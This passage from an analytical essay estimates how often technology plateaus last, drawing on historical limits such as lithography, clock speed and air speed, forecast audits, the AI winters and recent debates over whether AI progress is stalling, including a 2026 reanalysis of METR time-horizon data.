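Her count of growth periods is more useful here. Of the 56 groups, 50 grew, shrank and grew again at least once, and 116 of the 172 growth periods followed an earlier one in the same group. At most one interruption per group could still have been under way in 1990, so growth had resumed after at least 116 of 172 interruptions, or about two thirds. However, these were interruptions in inventive activity, and a technology's performance can improve while its patent stock shrinks or stay flat while it attracts plenty of patents.

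The S-curve is compatible with the repeated recoveries if each curve describes one approach and a new approach follows it. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the exponential trends in computing as many overlapping S-curves from different innovations. Foster could then be right about each approach but misleading about the field as a whole.

### Estimating a base rate

The base rate for lasting plateaus is the number that lasted divided by the number that began. Calculating it requires several decisions. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) provides the most convenient data for showing how those decisions affect the result. It covers 11 performance series, including bridge spans, tractor fuel efficiency and the land speed record, and contains 18 plateaus that lasted between 5 and 53 years, with an average of 21.

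An analyst first has to define a flat stretch. AI Impacts looked for visible changes on charts, without a statistical test, and included two periods in which the energy of particle accelerators rose slowly. A strict rule of no improvement would exclude those periods. A looser rule, such as growth at less than half the usual rate, would include many more.

The minimum length matters even more. A two-year pause is invisible on a chart that spans a century, and no plateau on the list is shorter than five years. Leaving out short pauses makes plateaus look more durable. A minimum of one year would make them look less durable by adding hundreds of product cycles and bad years that provide little evidence about limits.

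A plateau counts as lasting here if it continues for at least a decade, which is long enough to change a safety funder's plans even if growth resumes later. By that standard, 14 of the 18 plateaus lasted. Growth eventually resumed after 14 of the 18 too, but only ten plateaus are in both groups.

Three plateaus were clearly still under way when the data stopped: tractor efficiency after 30 years, the efficiency of steam power plants after ten, and the altitude record for human flight after 53. This problem is called censoring. The pulling power of locomotives was flat for ten years near the end of its series and is an ambiguous case, which the calculations here count as a fourth. Dropping these cases would make plateaus look too short, because long plateaus are the most likely to be unfinished. Treating them as if they had ended when the data did would have the same effect.

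The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics, which counts each case only while it is under observation. Four of the 18 plateaus ended at five years, so the estimated share lasting longer is 14/18. Two more were last observed at ten years, which leaves 12. One of those ended at 12 years, which lowers the estimate to 14/18 × 11/12, or 71%. Continuing this way gives an estimate of 45% lasting more than 20 years. A plain count gives 39%, because it treats the two plateaus last observed at ten years as if they had ended then.

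The last decision is whether to follow one device or the function it serves. Propeller aircraft can reach a lasting plateau in speed while air travel gets faster with jets. In the AI Impacts data, the intensity of the brightest artificial light stayed the same from 1943 to 1960, and then lasers raised it by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years. Lasers ended the plateau for light sources in general, but not for the older lamps. In the extreme case, where a new device produced every recovery on the list, all the old devices had plateaued for good.

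The table shows how much these decisions change the answer. The shares are illustrative calculations from the dates AI Impacts gives. One row also includes the chip data.

| What counts as a lasting plateau | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Ten years or more, leaving out unfinished plateaus | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Ten years or more, adding the five pauses in chip density | 14 of 23 | 61% |
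| More than 20 years, adjusted for censoring | estimate | 45% |
| Still flat when the data end | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| The old device never improved again | 5 to 18 of 18 | 28% to 100% |

The 18 cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests. AI Impacts notes that several of the plateaus fall in the Second World War, when research priorities changed. Andersen found a similar gap in patents, with no growth period starting between 1934 and 1946. A single war or depression can halt many technologies at once, so these plateaus are not independent. Other plateaus may reflect a lack of interest more than a technical limit. Cheap fuel, for example, gives manufacturers little reason to make tractors more efficient.

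For AI, it is better to count plateaus by function than by type of system, because the risks would keep growing if language models stopped improving and another kind of system took over. Counting this way makes lasting plateaus rarer, and the lighting data give a rough idea of how much. Average waits between improvements range from 3.6 to 19.7 years across the five kinds of lamp. If the improvements were independent, at least one of the five would improve about every 1.6 years. The best available lamp would improve less often, because many of those improvements would be to lamps that were behind the leader.

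### A range for short plateaus

None of these sources gives a clear rate. If AI progress went flat, funders would probably want to know after two or three years whether it would stay flat for ten, which is a narrower question than the one the table covers. The AI Impacts list cannot be used to answer it because the list omits nearly all the pauses that ended early.

The Step And Wait estimates allow a rough calculation if we assume that a technology's chance of a step is the same every year, however long it has already waited. The chance that a three-year wait reaches ten years is then e^(−7/a), where a is the technology's average wait in years. This gives 0.4% for magnetic storage, 21% for the median technology and 70% for incandescent lamps. For someone who thinks AI is equally likely to resemble any of the 25 technologies, the chance is 31%. This is higher than the median technology's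 21% because a three-year wait is itself evidence of a slow technology.

That figure is probably too low as a general rate, because the data include few technologies that firms abandoned and because even a trivial improvement counts as the end of a wait. It may be too high for AI, because newer technologies have had shorter waits and all five pauses in chip density ended within a decade. The 25 technologies are also individual devices, whereas several different methods can provide AI capability.

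A reasonable range for the probability that a plateau that has lasted three years will last at least ten is perhaps 10% to 50%. This range is a judgment about how large the biases are, not a statistical interval. To narrow it, someone would have to choose a set of technologies in advance, including ones that later failed, and follow every flat stretch of a fixed minimum length until it ended or the data ran out. Nobody seems to have done this.

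## Which predicted limits on technology failed, and which held?

A base rate doesn't account for why a particular technology might stop improving. Someone who knows the reason should be able to make a better forecast, and engineers and forecasters have often given such reasons in advance. The cases below are old enough to check. Some of the predicted limits failed, some held, and two were overcome only partly or after decades.

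### Optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits with light. A machine projects the image of a patterned plate, the mask, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. Finer lines mean more transistors on a chip. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found that industry experts had been predicting the end of this method since 1977. They started from a formula in optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

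resolution = k₁·λ/NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the resist and the rest of the process. A smaller resolution means finer lines. The experts took k₁ to be about 1, NA to be at most 0.167, and the shortest practical wavelength to be about 240 nanometres. That gives a limit of 1.44 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Electron beams and X-rays have much shorter wavelengths, so the experts expected one of them to replace optical lithography. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

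The cap on NA looked like physics but depended partly on what customers wanted. A larger lens has a smaller depth of focus, which is the margin within which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = k₂·λ/NA²

with k₂ about 0.5. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. Setting the second formula equal to three times the first gives NA = k₂/(3·k₁), or 0.167. As chipmakers got better at controlling their processes, a ratio of one became enough, and the same algebra then allowed an NA of 0.5. Nikon and Canon worked out how to build the larger lenses, and better resists lowered k₁. Henderson's explanation for the mistake is that years of small improvements to one design had led experts to treat current performance as an absolute limit.

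By 1994 the experts had moved the limit to 0.2 microns and expected a replacement within three or four years, but they were wrong again. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) describes how chipmakers kept using 193-nanometre lasers for several generations beyond the textbook formula's limit of about 69 nanometres. Engineers altered the masks so that the blurred image came out right, and they split dense patterns between several exposures.

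The industry moved to a much shorter wavelength, the 13.5 nanometres of extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), only around 2019. The newest EUV machines have an NA of 0.55 and can print lines 8 nanometres wide, according to *High NA EUV lithography* by imec, a Belgian research centre. That is 180 times finer than the limit predicted in 1977. The shorter wavelength accounts for a factor of about 18, the larger NA for 3.3, and a lower k₁ for 3.1. The Rayleigh criterion was right, but the experts had put the wrong numbers into it. imec puts the physical lower limit of k₁ at 0.25, which would allow lines of about 6 nanometres in a single exposure.

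The engineer Fabian Pease notes that electron beams had drawn a 10-nanometre feature long before this, in the early 1960s. They never displaced optical lithography because they were much slower, and Pease concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to replace it. Cost may now matter more than optics. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, puts the price of the new EUV machines at about $380 million each. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, argues that their adoption depends mainly on whether chipmakers can justify the expense.

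### The deaths of Moore's law

Moore's law, in its original sense, is the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, and people have announced its end many times. Gordon Moore made one of the first predictions of a limit in 1975. He attributed the growth to smaller components, larger chips, and layouts that wasted less space. According to Semiconductor Digest, he expected the gains from layout to run out within four or five years, which would slow the doubling from every year to every two years.

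Gordon Moore correctly predicted that growth in the number of components per chip would slow, although he based his argument on a type of memory chip that Intel soon abandoned. The lithographer Chris Mack tells the story in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015). Lists of failed predictions about Moore's law rarely mention this successful one.

Later predictions were about when the trend would end. In 2012, Scientific American's *Moore's Law* reported that even optimists, Moore included, expected trouble in about ten years. Mack thought 2015 might be the year when transistors stopped getting cheaper, because printing small features was becoming so expensive. Over the previous decade, the cost of a given area of finished silicon had risen by about 10% a year, while the area per transistor had shrunk by about 25% a year. The cost per transistor had therefore fallen by about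 17% a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). At the same rate of shrinking, it would have stopped falling if the cost per area had risen by a third each year. Chipmakers keep their costs private, so it is hard to check what happened next.

Whether these predictions failed depends on which version of Moore's law is meant. Transistor density is still increasing, and *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) describes plans for another twelve years of smaller transistors. But progress has been somewhat slower than the law predicts since about 2010, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*. In 2022, Nvidia's chief executive called the law dead, while Intel's disagreed. Mack counts three versions of the law, each with a different aim. People can claim that the law never died if they change its definition whenever a trend weakens.

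The true physical limits were too far from current practice to be much help in predicting the next decade, and the limits that seemed close were mostly engineering problems. Markov cites two calculations from basic physics that would give Moore's law another 150 and 600 years. Another physical limit, Landauer's limit, is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A 100-watt chip with a billion logic gates, running at 3 gigahertz, uses more than 10,000 times that per gate in each cycle.

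### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic cycles it completes per second. From the late 1980s to 2002 it doubled about every 18 months, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*. In April 2002 Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, forecast 30 gigahertz by 2010. Intel's fastest desktop chip then ran at 2.4 gigahertz, and the old trend would have taken it to nearly 100 by 2010. Gelsinger had allowed for a large slowdown and was still far too optimistic. Intel had a 3.8-gigahertz chip in late 2004, and ten years later standard processors had not doubled that speed.

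One of Gelsinger's colleagues had seen the problem coming. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, showed a chart on which the heat produced per unit of chip area was climbing towards that of a nuclear reactor. The power a circuit uses is roughly

P = C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it has to move), V the supply voltage and f the clock speed. For decades, engineers relied on a rule called Dennard scaling. If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of 1.4, C and V both fall by that factor and f can rise by it. Each transistor then uses half the power, and since twice as many fit into the same area, the heat per area stays the same.

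In the early 2000s this stopped working. Transistors had become so small that current leaked through them even when they were off, and lowering the voltage further would have increased the leakage. With the voltage fixed, the same shrinkage and increase in clock speed leave the power per transistor unchanged, so the heat per area doubles with each generation. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz chip in 2004.

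The limit on clock speed has held for over twenty years. In 2024, an Intel desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, 63% above the 2004 figure, while the old trend would have multiplied that figure by about 10,000. But total computing power per chip kept growing, because chipmakers put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores are an imperfect substitute for faster ones, because some steps in a program have to wait for others, which limits how much extra cores can speed it up. Markov reports that executives at Microsoft and IBM soon proclaimed the end of the multicore era too, but that limit failed. By 2024, AMD was selling a server processor with 192 cores.

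Clock speeds could go higher. Hobbyists have run processors above 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium, but few buyers would pay for such cooling when they can have more cores instead.

### Magnetic disk density

A hard disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains, and engineers increased the number of bits per square inch mostly by making the grains smaller. Heat can flip a grain's magnetisation at random, which erases data. The average time before a grain flips is

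τ = τ₀·e^(K·V/(k·T))

where τ₀ is about a billionth of a second, K measures how strongly the material holds its magnetisation, V is now the volume of the grain, and k·T is the thermal energy at temperature T. If K·V is 40 times k·T, a grain lasts about seven years. Halve its volume and it lasts half a second. Few engineering limits are this abrupt.

In 1997, Stanley Charap and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used this effect to estimate a limit of 36 gigabits per square inch. Disks passed it within about five years. IBM added a second magnetic layer that stabilised the first, and from 2005 manufacturers stood the magnetised regions on end, which left room for larger grains. Raising K also protects the data but makes it harder to write, so Seagate's latest method heats each spot with a laser for an instant while writing. The method reached the market many years later than the company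 had planned.

Density kept rising after each of these predictions, but much more slowly from about 2010. In 2009 Mark Kryder, formerly Seagate's technology chief, and Chang Soo Kim calculated that if density grew 40% a year, a small two-platter drive would hold 40 terabytes by 2020. In 2020 the largest drives of that size held 5 terabytes. By then, flash memory, which is faster and has no moving parts, had taken over laptops and phones, and disk makers had fewer customers to pay for further improvements. The predicted limits were wrong, but the physical effect behind them was real and made each later increase harder.

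### The air speed record

On 28 July 1976, an American SR-71 reconnaissance plane set the absolute speed record for aircraft at 3,529.6 km/h, which still stands. The record had risen from 755 km/h in 1939 to 1,822 in 1956 and 3,331 in 1965, so most of the slowdown dates from 1965 rather than 1976. No well-known prediction anticipated this limit, and many people had expected speeds to keep rising. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), a column by the economist John Kay, notes that anyone who extrapolated past progress in transport from 1966 would have expected far more than happened.

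Heat makes fast flight difficult. When air comes to rest against the nose of a plane, its temperature rises in proportion to the square of the plane's speed. At the record speed and a high altitude, the standard formula gives an air temperature of about 420 °C. At twice that speed, the result is roughly 1,850 °C, above the melting point of titanium, the SR-71's main material.

But faster flight was already possible. In 1967, the rocket-powered X-15 carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h, though it doesn't hold the record because a bomber lifted it into the air. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the long plateau to the limits of the last type of engine and a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything better. The lack of will seems more important. Satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot, and passengers would not pay enough for speed.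 Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003 and had no successor, so airliners today are about as fast as those of the 1960s.

### Oil and solar power

In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. He assumed that the country would produce 150 to 200 billion barrels in total, and drew curves of annual output so that the area under each curve equaled the assumed total. In later work he used a logistic curve for cumulative production, which makes annual output peak at the inflection point. Output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day according to the US Energy Information Administration, and by 2008 it had fallen to 5 million.

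Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to extract oil from shale. Output passed the 1970 peak in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. The country has now produced well over 200 billion barrels. Hubbert's estimate of total production depended on the methods and prices of his time. Still, the 1970 peak stood for 48 years, so plans based on his forecast would have held up for decades.

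The International Energy Agency (IEA) made the opposite mistake about solar power. Its 2009 outlook projected that world capacity would grow from about 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030, or about 10 gigawatts a year. The world was already installing more than that by 2010, and capacity passed 244 gigawatts in 2016. According to Astral Codex Ten, later outlooks kept projecting that yearly installations would level off, but installations kept growing.

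The IEA says that its outlooks are scenarios, not forecasts. Its main scenario shows where existing policies lead, and many subsidies had end dates. But governments renewed subsidies or introduced new ones, and mass production, above all in China, made solar panels so cheap that many projects no longer needed them. Under Wright's law, each year's installation lowers the cost, which encourages more installation. A scenario that leaves out most of this feedback will tend to show installation levelling off, although a prediction of levelling off that is repeated every year will eventually be right.

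### What the limits that held have in common

The table compares the cases on four features. The entries are judgments made with hindsight.

| Case | What the limit applied to | Basis | Another way forward | Did buyers keep paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical lithography | one method | physics, with the wrong numbers | better lenses, resists and light sources | yes |
| Moore's law | transistors per chip | engineering and cost | new transistor designs | yes |
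| Solar installation | the whole function | expiring subsidies | cheaper panels | yes, more each year |
| Clock speed | one part of performance | heat | more cores | yes, but for cores |
| Air speed | the whole function | heat and cost | rockets, at a very high price | no |
| Disk density | one device | thermal stability | new recording methods, flash memory | less than before |
| American oil | the whole function | size of known resources | imports, later shale | yes, once prices rose |

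The predicted limits on lithography, clock speed and disks all came from correct physics, so a basis in physics does not distinguish the limits that failed from those that held. The lithography prediction also relied on several values that engineers could change, and changing them gained a factor of 180. For clock speed, engineers had little left to change once they could not lower the voltage any further. It is therefore useful to find out which quantities a prediction holds fixed and whether anyone is working to change them. Markov similarly advises that understanding the assumptions behind a limit is the key to getting round it.

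Substitutes let the overall function keep improving, as extra cores did for computing, but they also make the limit on the original component more likely to last, because fewer people need to break it. Extra cores removed much of the reason to pursue faster clocks, and flash memory removed much of the reason to improve disks.

Air speed is the clearest case of a lasting plateau in a whole function, and there the money ran out before aircraft reached a physical limit. The reverse happened with oil, where high prices after 2000 paid for methods that had been uneconomic. A funder who hears that a technology is about to hit a limit should therefore ask who would pay to get past it, and how much.

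Seven cases are too few to test four features, and it is easy to find a pattern in examples chosen because their outcomes differ. Larger collections of forecasts are less selective.

### Audits of technology forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the panel judged about 45% of them accurate. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation for months or years was among the worst.

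Muehlhauser also worked out how confident the forecasters had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They described a separate list of 25 less likely innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they presumably considered each item on the main list more than 83% likely. If so, they were hugely overconfident. But Muehlhauser warns that many of the forecasts were vague, and that nobody asked other experts about the same innovations in 1967, so there is no baseline for comparison.

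About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications came true, compared with less than half in every other field. Similarly, Kay's column describes electronics as the one large area where extrapolating from the 1960s would have underestimated progress. Someone who remembers mainly the failed predictions about chips could easily conclude that experts are too pessimistic about technology in general, even though the forecasts on this list were too optimistic about most of it.

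*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), an earlier audit, is closer to the question of plateaus because it compared predictions of change with predictions that the status quo would continue. It examined predictions Americans had made over those fifty years, fewer than half of which had come true or were on the way to doing so. The two kinds of prediction did not differ significantly in accuracy. Expertise in the specific subject made no difference, and general technical expertise made little at best. On this evidence, a forecast that progress will stop or continue deserves no extra trust just because a specialist made it.

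Energy forecasters have made errors in both directions. According to Berkeley Lab's summary, a 2002 review by Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jon Koomey found that many major studies from the previous 50 years had overestimated US energy use in 2000. Forecasts of clean energy costs, by contrast, have usually underestimated progress. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) found that the large models used in climate policy had assumed solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, when they actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the first rate cuts costs by 23% and the second by 80%. Many of these models also set minimum costs, and real costs repeatedly fell below them.

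Meng and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of experts with simple formulas in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected forecasts that experts had given in structured interviews and surveys (expert elicitation), made hindcasts with Moore's and Wright's laws, and compared both with actual 2019 costs for the six energy technologies where this was possible.

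The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. But both approaches underestimated progress in almost every case. The formulas did better partly because they gave wider ranges, and the experts' ranges were again generally narrower in the same paper's forecasts for 2030. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports the authors' caution that six technologies are too few to show that formulas beat experts in general. Governments were also supporting these technologies heavily in those years, which favours fast progress.

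Social pressure may explain some of the experts' caution. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being laughed at if they forecast an 80% fall in costs within ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast. He added that prices could still stop falling, for example because of material shortages.

Experts do seem to be useful when asked about a technology's features. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each project had to customise them, but not what it would cost. They converted the answers into learning rates, based on what had happened with similar technologies. When they tested this method on three established technologies, solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges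 overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This gives some support to asking about the features in the table above rather than asking specialists when progress will stop.

### Why failed predictions are easier to remember

It makes a good story when someone does what was predicted to be impossible. Speakers at chip conferences like to list the times experts declared Moore's law dead, and Henderson chose to study lithography because its survival was unexpected. Limits that hold are less interesting, and people eventually think of them as facts about the technology instead of predictions that came true.

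Henderson cites the historian Edward Constant, who described how aerospace engineers used basic physics to predict the limits of the piston engine before jets replaced it. Their prediction held: in 2017, a heavily modified piston-engined racer averaged 855 km/h, only 13% above the 1939 record. Few people cite this as a successful forecast, because jets made the limit irrelevant to how fast people could fly.

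Counting predictions instead of limits also exaggerates how often limits fail. If someone predicts every year for 20 years that a trend will end that year, and it ends in the last year, 19 of the 20 predictions fail even though the limit was real. People also have more chances to be wrong about a technology that keeps improving for a long time, so lithography and solar power account for far more failed predictions than a technology that stalled quickly.

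The opposite bias is also possible. Christensen warned that a false limit can look real if engineers believe in it and stop trying. Moore's law may instead have benefited from belief in continued progress. Mack calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy because chipmakers worked to keep up with the pace they expected from competitors.

An unbiased sample would have to start from documents written before anyone knew the outcome and include every limit predicted in them, famous or not. Each prediction would need a measure, a value and a date, so that nobody could make it look correct later by changing a definition. Repeated predictions of the same limit should count once, and undecided cases need the same treatment as unfinished plateaus. The sample would also have to include limits that arrived without warning, like the one on air speed. Without those, it could show how often warnings were false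 but not how often forecasters missed a real limit.

For years, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors published the industry's consensus on what future chips would require and marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Its forecasts erred in both directions. Semiconductor Engineering notes that new generations of chips tended to arrive earlier than the roadmap predicted, while Markov points out that it forecast 10-gigahertz processors for a generation that ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

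## How have forecasts of an AI stall turned out?

AI progress has stalled before, but many forecasts of a stall have been wrong. METR's time horizon data goes back only to 2019, so the best evidence on older stalls is the record of who funded AI research and when they stopped.

### The AI winters

Collapses in AI funding, which researchers call AI winters, followed large promises. In 1965, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

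The earliest collapse was in neural networks, the method behind today's AI. The networks of the 1960s, called perceptrons, had a single trainable layer. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. Each weight must then exceed t, but their sum must not. The threshold also can't be negative, because two zeros must give 0. But two weights that each exceed t add up to more than 2t, which is at least t, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

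Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results of this kind in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). A second layer solves the problem, but nobody had a good way to train one, and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be unproductive. American funding for neural networks mostly ended, although the historian Mikel Olazaran has argued that it was already moving elsewhere before the book appeared. Small groups continued the research. Interest returned between 1982 and 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert's guess about extra layers was wrong, though their theorems were correct.

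In 1973 the British Science Research Council published a report in which the mathematician James Lighthill concluded that AI had delivered far less than its researchers had promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten options at each of ten steps, for example, has ten billion sequences to check. The council cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA also cut AI projects, partly because Congress wanted it to fund work with a direct military use. Both countries began funding AI heavily again in 1983, in response to Japan's ambitious Fifth Generation computer project. In the meantime, researchers at Stanford had built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics about as well as specialists did.

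MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules its makers collected by interviewing specialists. Companies bought many such systems in the 1980s, often with special computers to run them. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations became fast enough and cost much less. The programs were also expensive to update and failed badly on cases their rules didn't cover. DARPA cut its AI spending again, and Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without meeting its main goals. Funding recovered slowly from the mid-1990s, but many researchers avoided the term "AI" for another decade.

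| Stall | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons, from 1969 | one method, and most of its American funding | 13 to 17 years | rule-based AI, with generous funding |
| Lighthill report, from 1973 | public money, above all in Britain | about 10 years | research in smaller groups, including early expert systems |
| Expert systems, from 1987 | one method, its market and much public money | 6 years or more for the money | neural networks, statistical speech recognition |

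It is hard to say whether AI as a whole stopped improving, because nobody measured it on a common scale. Chess is one of the few abilities with a continuous record, and chess programs kept getting better throughout. In 1967 the best program played like an ordinary club player. Belle reached master strength in 1983, Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Much of that progress came from computer hardware, which kept getting faster regardless of AI budgets.

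The AI winters are good evidence that a single method or source of funding can disappear for a decade, but not that AI capability in general tends to plateau. Hand-written rules never regained their leading position, but neural networks recovered. A funder who had permanently given up on them in 1975 would have missed what is now the most important method.

### Calls of a stall since 2022

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger neural networks would not by themselves become reliable or learn to reason, and that AI needed to combine them with explicit symbols. ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 the following March. METR puts GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's, from November 2025, at 320 minutes, about 90 times as long. The essay was wrong as a forecast of a stall, though Marcus was right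 that models would go on inventing facts. Much of the later progress came from reasoning training and from tools such as code interpreters, not just larger networks, but it did not require replacing deep learning.

Forecasts of a data shortage were more precise. In October 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would probably exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. They said that growth might slow unless developers found new data or learned to use it more efficiently. In 2024 they revised their forecast, estimating that models would use the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to work well. The condition in the original forecast mattered more than the date, because developers started generating training material with AI models and used more reinforcement learning,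 which depends less on human text. Human text became a scarcer input, but capabilities kept growing.

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading AI companies were getting disappointing returns from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. The reports were largely right about pretraining. OpenAI released the model at the centre of them as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for developers that summer. But anyone who took the reports as evidence that AI capability was stalling was misled, because a substitute for larger pretraining runs already existed. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and in December it demonstrated a successor, o3. Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that o3's results were "well beyond what was anticipated", although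 the eventual release was slower and less impressive.

GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In the New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's 50% time horizons: 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous record holder, Grok 4, and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. One commenter doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year, and none did.

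Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reported that METR's time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days over the long run, but that the data also fitted a single jump with o3 followed by growth near the old rate. It noted weaker returns to pretraining and suggested that GPT-5 probably didn't use a much better pretrained model than its predecessors. It forecast doublings every 170 days and lowered its estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. But it took the year's progress as evidence against AI having plateaued soon after GPT-4.

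Part of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from measurement. Its time horizon was 47% longer than o3's on METR's old task suite, but 77% longer on the enlarged one. Frequent releases also made each step look small. GPT-5's time horizon was about 60 times GPT-4's, but users had already seen most of that gain in the models released in between.

The forecast that the horizon would double every 170 days was also too low. It implied a horizon of roughly 16 to 24 hours by late November 2026, depending on which estimate for GPT-5 it starts from. Faisal reports that by then, recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

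These forecasts don't show how often predictions of an AI stall fail, because people remember the famous ones. Most identified a real problem with one input but underestimated how soon another input would make up for it. A future forecast could be right about the whole field if no substitute is ready, so its plausibility depends partly on what else developers could scale up and whether they have already started.

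### The Wharton paper

The most detailed statistical case for a slowdown was *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026 by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. They reanalysed METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), each of which had been the best when it came out. METR had modelled the growth as exponential by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, and the line explained 98% of the variation. METR had also tried a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

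Ge and colleagues fitted their own logistic curve,

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d the release date, σ the logistic function and γ the ceiling. They chose the three constants to make the squared errors in h as small as possible. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this date implies a low ceiling. METR then estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A rough reconstruction of the fit from METR's figures puts the ceiling at about three and a half hours.

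The paper's other model tries to explain why growth had looked exponential until then. It splits capability into a base part, which comes from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and a reasoning part:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, which is zero for models that don't reason. In the main version, both follow logistic curves. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability had passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning ability would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Their forecasts stay close to METR's until about July 2026 and then level off.

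The two parts multiply, so a new technology can keep total growth going as an old one runs out. Ge and colleagues proved this for a simplified case with k technologies that each follow a logistic curve, with takeoffs spaced at regular intervals. Each technology grows by the same percentage per unit of time while it is far below its ceiling, so at first the total growth rate is k times that of a single technology. The total rate drops by one technology's rate each time a technology matures, and reaches zero after the last one. With three technologies, it falls from 3 times a single technology's rate to 2, 1 and then 0.

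This theorem assumes a fixed number of technologies from the start, so it does not show that AI will plateau. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model builds in a plateau unless another breakthrough comes, and they leave others to estimate how likely a breakthrough is. The simplified case also predicts that percentage growth will slow along the way, but METR's data show the opposite. The fitted two-part model is more realistic than the theorem because it allows growth to accelerate for a while when reasoning is introduced.

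The paper compares how closely each curve fits the data. The squared errors it reports are consistent with horizons measured in minutes, so their square roots, shown below, give a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root | What the fit optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 | squared error in minutes |
| Two-part, logistic | 204 | 14 | predicted success on tasks |
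| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 | squared error in logarithms |
| Two-part, flexible spline | 512 | 23 | predicted success on tasks |
| Two-part, exponential | 2,875 | 54 | predicted success on tasks |

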